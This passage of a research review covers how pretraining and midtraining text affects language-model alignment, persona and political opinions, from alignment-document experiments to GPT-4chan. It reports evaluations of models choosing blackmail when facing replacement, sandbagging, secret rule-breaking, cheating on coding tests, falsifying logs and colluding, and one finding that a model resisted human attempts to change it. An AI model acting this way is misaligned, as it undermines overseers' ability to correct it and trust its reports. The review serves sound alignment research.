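Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on fiction, and the results suggest how quickly the effect fades as the text becomes less like the test. One set of stories put loyal AI companions into old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Another featured a virtuous being with an invented name, and the researchers then told the model that it was this being. The stories did much less than the documents written around the test scenarios, although those about the invented being did bring some improvement over the unfiltered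 model. Much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and small models may not generalize from a kind companion in a novel to an AI choosing whether to copy itself to another server. Anthropic has since had better results from training Claude models on stories about well-behaved AIs. Forum posts are seldom as concentrated as the synthetic documents, so their effect is probably closer to the weak one from fiction.

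A more important limitation is that the questions spell out both actions, and one is plainly what a bad AI would do. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time. When they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that option 99 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that the questions are valid. It does show that the answer key is sound, but it also shows that a capable model can easily recognise the expected answer. An answer chosen under these conditions is closer to a stated goal than to actual behaviour. In a real task nobody lists the options, and a model could take a misaligned action without ever facing an obvious test of character.

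### The argument that post-training matters more

Before these results came out, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) had argued that the concern was overdone. The group had a personal interest in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, and some readers had complained that publishing a story about AIs turning on humanity might help bring it about.

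Its main claim is that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. Claude was trained on plenty of science fiction about hostile AIs, but it behaves more or less like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. It even seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet do not. Its unintended faults, such as flattering users, tend to come from what post-training rewarded.

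The AI Futures Project expected this imbalance to grow as reinforcement learning took up more of training. The group thought that training on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers would give models new goals, such as succeeding at any cost or gaining power. It admitted it had no formal argument linking a training stage's share of the computing to how much that stage shapes a model's values.

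For direct evidence, the AI Futures Project turned to an experiment that Hu ran at Anthropic. Hu trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The version trained on the cheating documents was more likely to cheat. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour cut the cheating sharply, though a slight increase remained in one condition. The AI Futures Project concluded that self-fulfilling misalignment is real but requires special conditions, namely that the documents are very prominent and little corrective training follows.

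The results of Tice and colleagues support part of this. Their example conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what the models had read before, yet post-training closed more than half of the gap between the models that read documents at the very end. So a stage of training can have far more influence than its size suggests. But a gap of 33 points remained after two million conversations, which is still large. The AI Futures Project could reply that those conversations hardly touched on deception or power-seeking, and that post-training aimed at these problems would have closed the gap.

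The AI Futures Project's practical argument is stronger. A single essay is a tiny fraction of the training text, and Tice and colleagues needed billions of targeted tokens to produce the results in their main experiment. The project adds that if the problem proved serious, developers could remove the offending text from their training data or add large amounts of text about good AIs, which would be much easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about the danger.

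### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated the experiment with a larger model and added the kind of reinforcement learning that Tice and colleagues had left out. The researchers started with a model that had been through ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents that Tice and colleagues had published (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same quantity of misalignment documents, and a third on neither.

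All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, first on example solutions and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that nothing would directly correct or reinforce the effect of the documents. In every later test, the models reasoned in writing before they answered or acted.

As expected, the model trained with alignment documents did best on the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the model trained with misalignment documents did worst, and the model trained with neither was in between. But all three scored much better than in the original experiment, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

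OpenAI then gave the models seven conversational tests. One drew on real ChatGPT conversations in which models tend to deceive the user. In another, the model faced replacement and had the means to blackmail the person responsible. In five of the tests, it made little difference whether a model had been trained on documents about good AIs or bad ones. The model trained on alignment documents did better on the blackmail test, while the model trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

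The last set of tests measured how the models behaved while carrying out tasks. Some tested for secret rule-breaking and deliberate underperformance. Others set programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. On average, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on alignment documents was the best of the three at resisting collusion with other agents and at not falsifying logs, but the worst at a task that involved checking long documents.

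In the conversation tests, both models trained on extra documents did at least as well as the model trained without them. This resembles the result from Tice and colleagues in which a model improved after training on text about misbehaving AIs. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more prominent to the model, and that this matters more than how the AIs in the documents behave. If so, the idea that models imitate the AIs described in their training text is at best incomplete.

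In tests far from the training text, reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents, as the AI Futures Project would have predicted. But the group had also expected training on mathematics and code to produce ruthless models, and scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail improved as this training went on. The experiment covered only one modest-sized model, so it does not rule out the ruthlessness that the group expected from much longer training.

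### Why the two experiments came out differently

On the questions both groups used, the two experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The remaining apparent disagreement comes from tests that only OpenAI ran. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to carry out long tasks with tools, so perhaps their documents would have had no effect on such tasks either.

Written reasoning could account for some of the difference in effect size. Tice and colleagues took each base model's answer from the probabilities it gave to two letters, so the model wrote no reasoning first. When a model first writes out what each option involves, its reasoning can include the fact that one option means deceiving its developers. Its answer then depends on that reasoning as well as on any expectation it picked up from the documents. OpenAI's models also started from a much higher level,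 which left less room for improvement.

The post-training methods also differed. Tice and colleagues used only examples and preference pairs, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which works on the model's own attempts and so may do more to replace habits acquired from text. The amount of safety training cannot explain why the effect survived better in the Tice experiment. That experiment included 150,000 safety conversations and OpenAI's included none, which should have weakened the effect more in the Tice experiment.

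OpenAI's documents also probably made up a smaller share of its model's training text. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that Tice and colleagues used in their late-training experiments, and did not dilute them with other text. But a production model has already been trained on much more text. If OpenAI's model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is plausible given the training sets of recent open models, the documents would have made up about 0.003 percent of the total, compared with about 0.09 percent for the smaller models. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

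OpenAI changed the model, the dose, the post-training and the tests all at once, so its experiment cannot show which of these mattered. But the effect faded from familiar questions to conversations to practical tasks within a single set of models, where the dose and the post-training were the same throughout. Distance from the training text is therefore the best-supported explanation for the fading. This also suggests that an agent's answers to a questionnaire about AI dilemmas may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

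### Writing the Assistant's own reactions into the corpus

OpenAI suggested further research, including adding text earlier in training and showing a model good behaviour instead of describing it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wanted the training text to include a well-behaved character from the first token, so that post-training could attach the Assistant to this character instead of assembling one from web text.

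Suppose a post on the repair forum explains how to bypass the lock that stops a washing machine from opening while the drum spins. Partway through the post, the researchers would insert a marker that introduces the assistant, followed by a short first-person comment such as "I want to help people fix their own machines, but I wouldn't help anyone disable this lock, because a child could lose a finger." The post then continues, and the model learns to predict both the post and the comment.

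The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the comments, which Minder and colleagues call reflections. It worked from a constitution, a written list of principles, and could cite the relevant articles in each reflection. It saw only the part of each document before the insertion point. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and went into 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus, but added only about half a percent to its length.

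According to dlab-spp's *mt 3b instruct*, the description that accompanies one of the finished models, the model's attention is arranged so that a reflection does not affect how the original document continues. In the example, the model continues the forum member's writing without attending to the comment, so the corpus gains the Assistant as a character without making the forum member sound like it.

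Half of the annotated text consisted of documents that an automatic classifier had marked as harmful, and the other half consisted of randomly selected harmless documents. The classifier was unreliable. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents from the classifier's most harmful category, Claude agreed with the label for fewer than 3 percent and judged 61 percent benign. Much of the character's commentary was therefore about product safety sheets, spam and other dull material.

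Tice and colleagues used documents that were mostly about AIs, whereas the reflections are written in the voice of the character the model will later have to play, a difference that is relevant to learning by imitation. In a trial with smaller models, third-person reflections made little difference to the model's grasp of the constitution, and first-person reflections did better. This is some evidence that the voice matters as well as the content, though the post-training examples were also in the first person, so a match in style may explain part of the benefit.

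### What the reflections changed at two sizes

Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They trained five versions at each size: one with no reflections, one that skipped training on the harmful documents, and three that had reflections from the start, only in midtraining, or at both stages. They then trained every model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's replies followed the constitution and contained reflections in the same style.

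The main test of values had 678 questions, each with four options, only one of which complied with the constitution. Among the 3-billion-weight models, the version trained with reflections from the start chose correctly 66.7 percent of the time, and the version without them 55.2 percent. The smaller models scored 37 percent with reflections and 26 percent without. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the smaller model without reflections had learned almost nothing that the test could detect.

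A second test used two-option dilemmas not used in training, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The larger model trained with reflections from the start chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while the model without reflections ranked learning and creativity first. At the smaller size, the difference in risky choices was only 2 points and the ranking of values hardly changed. Minder and colleagues infer that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger models were also trained on five times as much text.

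The result was reversed for dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human attempts to change it, where the larger model without reflections made the fewest risky choices. A character with firmer values may be less willing to let people alter them, which would be a serious drawback in a method for making AI safer. But some categories contained few questions, and Minder and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

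These tests measure a real but faint preference. When asked a four-option question in the usual way, the models picked A, the first letter, about 95 percent of the time, so a user would mostly have seen that letter rather than the preference. To cancel out the bias toward the first letter, the researchers presented every question in all four rotations and added up the probabilities.

The reflections also had little visible effect until the model was post-trained on conversations in the matching style. At the end of pretraining, the larger model scored 52.1 percent on the constitution questions with reflections from the start and 49.3 percent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. When Minder and colleagues post-trained on the same requests with ordinary replies instead, the advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. They call the necessary link persona binding.

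To test whether the effect came entirely from the post-training conversations, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections from the start still cited that article about a fifth as often as it did when those conversations were included. The model without reflections never cited it, since it had no way to know the article existed. The Assistant was therefore using something learned in pretraining that no post-training example had shown it.

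If binding works as Minder and colleagues think, training on the repair forum's posts alone might never lead the Assistant to adopt Oldspanner's views. But a developer who happened to post-train on replies that resembled a forum's writing could bring out more of the forum's character in the Assistant than the replies contained.

### Whether it helps to start early

One version included reflections from the start and the other only in midtraining, but both trained on exactly the same words, so comparing them is an unusually fair test of timing. At the larger size, starting early reduced risky choices in the dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with midtraining alone. It also raised the score on the hardest constitution questions by 14 points. The ranking of values changed little when reflections were added only in midtraining, compared with using none.

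Against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful), midtraining alone worked as well as starting early, or slightly better. Further training on chemistry texts easily weakened this protection in every version, raising the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back down. The versions that started early also lost some of their advantage on values, but they stayed ahead of the others.

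Tice and colleagues found that alignment documents worked about as well at the very end of training as they did throughout. The most likely explanation for the difference is that late training is enough when the text closely resembles the test. Their documents worked through the same kinds of choice that the model later faced, and Minder and colleagues' post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests, which is what the jailbreak tests measure. The model had no such preparation for the dilemmas about drug trials and similar subjects, and only an early start helped on those. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and the evidence that an early start helps is thin. It comes from one training run of each version, and the error margins that Minder and colleagues report account for variation between questions but not between runs. At the smaller model size, starting early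 improved results on the same dilemmas by only about 4 points.

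## Questionnaire studies of models trained on one community

Other models wrote most of the added text in the pretraining experiments, so the researchers had no real community to compare their results with. A separate line of research uses text written by real communities. Surveys are slow and expensive, and some groups refuse to answer them, so the usual aim is to let social scientists train a model on a group's posts and survey the model instead.

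Researchers train one copy of a model on each community's writing, ask every copy the same questions, and compare the answers with those of real members. For example, they might train one copy on the repair forum and another on a forum for gadget collectors, ask both about extended warranties, and check whether the copies' answers differ in the same way as the members' answers. The comparison with real members is the hardest step, and most of the studies replace it with something easier or leave it out.

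### From a tweet to a survey answer

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) carried out the whole procedure for the two main American parties. They counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They collected about 4.76 million tweets from each side and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set for ten passes. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and this version has only 124 million weights, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

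For comparison, they used a survey by the American National Election Studies, an academic project that polls voters. In April 2020 it asked 3,080 adults to rate 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. Democrats gave Anthony Fauci, a scientist who advised the government on Covid-19, an average of 66.7, and Republicans gave him 58.3.

To get the models' ratings, the researchers had each model complete the sentence "Dr. Anthony Fauci is the" 1,000 times. A separate program labelled each completion positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the model's score was the average label. With invented counts as an example, if the Democratic model wrote 500 positive, 300 neutral and 200 negative completions, it would score (500 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.3. If the Republican model wrote 300 positive, 300 neutral and 400 negative ones, it would score −0.1. The models would get this item right because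 the Democratic score is higher, as in the survey. The real models also put the parties in the right order on Fauci.

Over five runs, the trained models were right 97.3 percent of the time, or on about 29 of the 30 items. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70 percent. GPT-2 without this training scored at most 77.3 percent when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, scored 93.3 percent with the best of four prompt wordings and 83.3 percent with each of the others. A baseline that generated no text, and only averaged the sentiment of real tweets mentioning a person's surname or a group's name, also scored 93.3 percent.

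Training a model therefore beat a simple search by about one item. The two methods may also have been more alike than they seem, because the trained models copied roughly two thirds of their sentences from tweets in their training data. Copied tweets are good evidence of what members write, but they only weakly suggest that the model has opinions it could apply to something new.

The scoring also misses errors of degree, because it counts only which party's rating is higher. When the prompt ended in "is a", the Republican model's two likeliest next words for Fauci were "liar" and "joke", yet the Republicans in the survey rated him above the midpoint of the scale. A model that called him a liar every time could have done just as well on this test. Both models also rated Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, quite highly, but Republicans in the survey gave him 29 out of 100. Jiang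 and colleagues think this reflects who uses Twitter. The survey respondents were not the people who had written the tweets, so some mismatch was likely however well the models learned.

### Too many passes over the data

In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) trained GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, separately on six collections of posts and replies, each with between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples. Two collections were about investing, one came from a Christian forum, one came from a Muslim forum, and two were about Covid-19, including the posts of a since-banned Reddit forum that opposed pandemic restrictions. Wald and Pfahler then gave each model prompts such as "What do you think about", followed by the name of a social group, and scored the sentiment of 13,300 replies per model from −1 to 1.

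The Christian forum's model had an average sentiment score of 0.32 on prompts about Christians, almost the same as GPT-Neo before the training. On prompts about Muslims, the average fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The Muslim forum's model did not favor its own side, averaging 0.17 on prompts about Christians and 0.14 on prompts about Muslims. Nobody asked the members of either forum, so it is unclear how closely these numbers match their views. The sentiment scores are also crude. Before training on any community, GPT-Neo scored 0.43 on prompts about rich people and 0.01 on prompts about poor people, and the scoring program counts the word "poor" as negative.

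Wald and Pfahler made only two passes over each collection. When they made more, the models tended to ignore the prompt and write about the community's usual themes. A model trained for too many passes on the repair forum might answer a question about taxes with advice on drum bearings. It would have absorbed the forum's writing, but a questionnaire could no longer measure its opinions. Wald and Pfahler give no figures for this effect, and the limit of two passes is unlikely to hold for every model. Jiang and colleagues made ten passes and still got usable answers, perhaps because their prompts were the beginnings of sentences that a community member might well have tweeted.

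### Surveying chat models

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were hard to survey with multiple-choice questions because neither was trained to follow instructions. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) instead trained chat models on examples written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o read batches of 50 comments on one topic from each of several subreddits (Reddit forums), then wrote questions and the answer each community would give. The open-ended questions became training examples and the multiple-choice questions became the test. The study covered five political subreddits and three about dieting, weight loss and eating disorders.

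On the political questions, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the answer key 60 percent of the time when the prompt didn't name the subreddit they were meant to represent. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent. But the untrained model scored 62 percent when told to answer as members of the named subreddit would, and combining training with naming the subreddit raised the score only to 63 percent. With GPT-3.5, training scored 59 percent and naming the subreddit scored 51 percent, but naming did slightly better on topics missing from the training examples. These models had evidently learned a good deal about well-known subreddits in pretraining, so training on a community's posts should matter more when the community is obscure, like the repair forum.

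The answer key is a more serious problem. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the key, so a trained model could score well by learning GPT-4o's impression of a subreddit. Human annotators who searched the subreddits themselves agreed with the key on 50 to 75 percent of a small sample of questions, depending on the subreddit. He and colleagues consider this strong agreement for most subreddits, but it is low for a key used to grade other models. They also posted the questions for members to answer, but moderators immediately removed the posts, and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts.

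Several of the same researchers studied Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) identified six communities from patterns of retweeting, including one that promoted eating disorders and another that campaigned against that community. For each community, they trained a copy of Llama-3 on up to 10,000 tweets, presented as replies to instructions such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 general examples so that the models would still follow other instructions.

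The models wrote convincing tweets. A specialist compared 300 of them with tweets from a model that had not been trained on the community's writing but had 250 real examples in its prompt. The specialist judged the trained model's tweet closer to the community in 248 of the 300 comparisons.

The researchers then gave the trained models a clinical screening questionnaire for eating disorders, without naming any community in the prompt. They collected 50 answers to each question and kept the most common one. Five of the questions form a score for concern about weight, from 0 to 100. The model trained on a community that promotes eating disorders scored 45, the model trained on a community about keto and other diets scored 33, and the other four models scored between 13 and 17. Chu and colleagues note that this order fits what the communities post.

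Some of the individual answers do not fit the communities. The model with the highest score answered that it worried about its weight a little less than other people did. The diet community's model answered that it had never been on a diet. The model of the community opposed to eating disorders answered that it was "moderately afraid" of gaining three pounds. The study's scoring rules treat that answer as a warning sign, but the published results do not count it as one. The combined score can thus rank the communities plausibly even when several of the answers behind it make little sense. No community members took the questionnaire, so the models' answers could be checked only against common sense.

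### Recognisable communities and realistic text

*RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these projects, studies how the definition of a community affects a model trained on it, without using a questionnaire. The researchers collected 16,061,338 comments from 112 subreddits related to well-being in cities and grouped the same users in five ways. For each grouping, they trained a version of Granite 4.1, an IBM model with 3 billion weights, on the ten largest groups, using a memory-saving form of LoRA and one pass over the data. The prompt always named the group whose reply the model had to write.

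They scored the generated comments in several ways, two of which gave conflicting results. One score measures how well a simple classifier can tell which of the ten groups a comment is supposed to come from. Guessing would score about 0.1, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The other, MAUVE, measures how closely the generated comments as a whole resemble real ones (higher is closer).

| How users were grouped | Recognisable as the group | Resemblance to real comments |
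|---|---|---|
| By the subreddit they used most | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| By shared subreddits | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| By shared subreddits and similar writing | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| By who replied to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| By similar writing alone | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The more recognisable the groups were, the less the text resembled real comments. This may be because a model told to write as a member of a subreddit overuses whatever sets that subreddit apart. Real members of the repair forum write many comments that could appear on any forum, such as "Thanks, that worked", so a model that mentions binners in every reply would be easier to recognise but less realistic.

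Subject matter may also explain part of the pattern, since subreddits cover different topics and their comments could be easier to tell apart whoever writes them. Running the same classifier on real comments would help separate the two explanations by showing how recognisable the groups were to begin with. All five versions still resembled real comments more closely than the untrained model, which scored 0.025.

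### How a caricature can score well

*CoMPosT* (2023), a study of how language models simulate people, defines a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates its subject's distinguishing features in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. Caricature makes it harder to measure whether a model has taken on a community's views, because several of the tests give caricatures higher scores.

Suppose members of the repair forum rate extended warranties at 40 out of 100 on average, and the general public rates them at 55. A model that always answers 0 puts the two groups in the right order, so it passes the kind of test that Jiang and colleagues used. A classifier would also recognise it easily, but its answer is 40 points below the members' average. Measuring the distance from that average would expose this error. But if half the members answer 10 and the other half 70, the average is still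 40, and a model that always answers 40 would show no error even though no member gives that answer.

Averages can also mislead. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the reactions of 207 subreddits when the prompt described the community. The description made the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, much better at matching each subreddit's overall attitude. Most of that improvement disappeared for reactions to individual posts. These models had no extra training, but a model trained on a forum's posts might likewise learn that the forum is bad-tempered without learning what annoys its members.

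The wording of the questions limits the evidence too. Ghaffari and colleagues named the community in the prompt, and Jiang and colleagues supplied the start of a sentence that a member might have tweeted. Chu and colleagues named no community, but they asked the model when it last went on a diet, a question that makes sense only for a person with a body. He and colleagues referred to "your subreddit" in some of their questions. These prompts all encourage the model to write as a member, which it can do well even if its Assistant persona has not changed.

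A model could match members' opinions perfectly without having their goals, just as a person can dislike extended warranties and do nothing about it. These questionnaires did not include any decisions for a model to make, such as the choice between repairing and replacing appliances described earlier.

### Whether the opinions reach an ordinary assistant

More recent experiments have questioned models without giving them a persona in the prompt. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned either right or left. The answers were measured in tone and factually defensible. When the models were then asked about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, their answers moved in the same political direction as the economics answers. Their answers on neutral matters such as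 jigsaw puzzles hardly changed. When asked openly what it thought of various social groups, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4.1 never did.

The effect was weaker when Graham and colleagues rewrote the same answers in ChatGPT's usual tone. Under the persona selection model, this could be because an answer that sounds like the Assistant is little evidence that someone else is speaking, whereas a dry academic voice suggests a different kind of writer, who may hold the political views typical of that group. If so, a community's style may help transfer its opinions to the Assistant. But raw forum threads differ from these training examples, which were formatted as the Assistant's own replies and all leaned the same way.

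Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, used more ordinary text and measured something closer to behaviour. They trained copies of two Qwen3 models on Wikipedia articles, and other copies on articles about the same 52,304 subjects in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), Grokipedia's biographies of Republican politicians are on average further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats are about the same.

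The trained models, with no assigned persona, then debated simulated users over five turns. Elbouanani and colleagues recorded how often a model ended up accepting a user's argument. Users with different politics could defend the same position for different reasons. For example, two users might deny that a company's only duty is to make profits, one objecting to the exploitation of workers and the other to the neglect of national industry.

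After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted arguments from left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-leaning users. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted arguments from left-leaning users 1.2 points less often than those from right-leaning users. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The models were not asked for their opinions, so training changed more than how they described themselves. However, the change stayed close to the subject of the training text. Grokipedia is also written by a language model, so it has no community whose views the answers could match.

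Comparing two sets of training text is useful because almost any further training can shift a model's political answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that models' scores on a popular political questionnaire changed after training on ordinary tasks such as summarising text, and also changed with the wording of the prompt. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), one model was trained to favour sports teams from coastal parts of the United States and another to favour southern teams. The researcher expected each model to drift toward its region's politics. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to the left or right, and the models became somewhat less coherent. A researcher who had trained only the southern model could easily have mistaken that change for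 the influence of southern opinion.

It is also uncertain how much of a community's outlook would survive later post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the political lean of the training text correlates strongly with the positions of most base models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and chat versions of three model families and attributed their partisan lean mainly to post-training. The two findings are compatible if base models pick up opinions from text and post-training then adds a lean of its own to the Assistant.

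Post-training can also make opinions harder to see. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers to political questions rose from 3 percent for the base version of one Gemma model to 22 percent for the chat version. It rose from 0 to 11 percent for a Llama model and from 5 to 16 percent for a Qwen model. A questionnaire can't show whether a neutral answer means that the Assistant has no leaning or only that it has learned not to reveal one.

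A direct test would take a model already trained as an assistant and train one copy on a community's raw posts and another on an equal amount of unrelated text. Both copies and real members of the community would then answer the same ordinary questions that don't mention the community. None of these experiments does all of this, though the models trained on 4chan's political board did learn from raw posts.

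## Heavy training on 4chan, X and AI safety writing

GPT-4chan, the best-known model trained on raw forum posts, scored higher on a test of truthfulness after training on one of the most hostile boards on the internet. Others have since trained models on the same board, on posts from X (formerly Twitter) and on writing about AI safety. The models' style visibly changed in the 4chan and AI safety cases. It is harder to tell what else changed in any of the three, and the truthfulness result shows that test scores can easily mislead.

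### GPT-4chan and its truthfulness score

4chan is an anonymous message board, and /pol/, short for "politically incorrect", is its politics section. /pol/ is lightly moderated, and many of its users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model trained to write like them. He started from GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion weights, and trained it on three and a half years of posts. According to The Next Web, there were more than 134.5 million of them. According to the model's published description, ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, the posts date from between 2016 and 2019, and he trained the model on them in a single pass.

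The imitation was good enough to confuse people for a while. The Gradient (2022) describes how Kilcher had bots post the model's output on /pol/, where they wrote over 30,000 messages in a few days, including about 15,000 in one 24-hour period, more than a tenth of the board's posts in that time. Users worked out that a bot was responsible mainly because it posted so often and in so many threads. Kilcher said the model had captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever", so it had picked up attitudes as well as slang. He also recalled the bots making somewhat incoherent statements about themselves. That would make sense if the model was inventing a new poster for each message, much as a chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't settle on one object at the start.

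The model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, was surprising. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. A model that has learned the misconception from human writing will tend to repeat it. The best model in the paper was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models tended to do worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

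GPT-4chan scored higher than both GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3, and Kilcher presented it as more truthful than GPT-3. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, it scored 22.5 percent, about the same as the 22.6 percent expected from random guessing. GPT-J and GPT-3 had done worse than guessing because the wrong options were things people often write. The Gradient argues that training on /pol/ probably made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would be enough to raise its score. By this argument, training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more.

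GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal or an irrelevant remark can pass, and an insult may well pass too. The grader was a version of GPT-3 trained to rate answers, and its training data probably included few answers in the style of /pol/.

A character who distrusts everything might also reject popular misconceptions along with popular truths. That would be a real change in the opinions the model expresses, but a score no better than guessing is poor evidence for it.

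### Yotsuba and the opposite result

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a newer model built on the same idea. Its developers continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on more than two million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ collection. It reproduces the board's tone, slang and formatting. But its TruthfulQA score went down, from 56.3 for the original Qwen model to 48.5. frzr-labs take this to mean that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire makes a model worse at picking out facts, and they point out the contrast with GPT-4chan.

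The two projects scored the test differently. GPT-4chan's 22.5 percent is the share of questions on which the model gave its highest probability to the only true answer on the list. Yotsuba's score is the share of the total probability that the model gave to true answers, on lists that can contain several of them. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a false answer 0.4. Under the second method, the true answers have 0.4 of the total 0.8, so the model scores 50 percent. Under the first method, with only one of the true answers on the list, the model gets the question wrong because it gave the false answer a higher probability.

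The figures are therefore not comparable, but the models' starting points can still explain why one score rose and the other fell. Imagine that training on /pol/ makes a model answer 30 percent of the multiple-choice questions at random and leaves the rest of its answers alone. Its new score is then

0.7 × old score + 0.3 × 22.6.

The same damage would raise the score of a model that began below chance, from 18 percent to 19.4, and lower the score of one that began above it, from 50 percent to 41.8. Qwen 2.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-J, so its score had further to fall, and the two results could differ even if both models learned the same things from the board.

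Yotsuba's scores on other tests also look like general damage. Its competition mathematics score fell from 36.3 to 27.8 percent, slightly more than its TruthfulQA score fell, and it is hard to see how conspiracy theories would cause that. Its scores also fell by 3.9 points on school mathematics and by 1.8 on a broad test of academic knowledge. Loss of earlier training is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the TruthfulQA drop, which would not require the model to have adopted the board's beliefs. Many of the threads also discuss images that the model never saw, and frzr-labs suspects that this makes its writing less coherent.

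Yotsuba writes convincing /pol/ threads, but its scores on tests of prejudice and moral judgement differed little from those of the original model, Qwen 2.5. One test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Qwen 2.5 did so 66.5 percent of the time and Yotsuba 68.9 percent. On a set of everyday moral judgements, Yotsuba was slightly more accurate, at 64.7 percent compared with 63.5 percent.

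One likely reason is that the tests do not look like threads. frzr-labs trained Yotsuba on posts in a fixed layout, with markers for the start of a thread and for each post, so it may write as a /pol/ user only when those markers appear. Someone could check this by putting the moral questions inside a thread and comparing the answers.

### What post-training does with a 4chan voice

Both 4chan models started from a base model, and neither developer then trained the result to be an assistant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did add assistant training in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They first pretrained a series of Olmo models, each with about a billion weights, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding /pol/ text as 0 to 25 percent of the mixture. They trained on each mixture twice to reduce the influence of chance.

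Before post-training, the models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. On prompts about minority groups, an automatic toxicity rating from 0 to 100 averaged 41.4 for the model with no 4chan and 49.5 for the one with 10 percent. Post-training reversed the order. The scores were 39.3 and 37.6 with example conversations alone, and 38.9 and 27.5 with preference training, which lowered toxicity far more in the model trained on 4chan. The advantage shrank somewhat at higher doses, and the model with 20 percent 4chan scored 29.3.

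Li and colleagues think a model trained on a lot of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without changing much else. Tice and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their finding that early exposure to stories about misaligned AIs could improve the finished assistant. The explanation has more support in the 4chan experiment, because both preference training and an instruction to be respectful worked better on the model whose training data was 10 percent 4chan.

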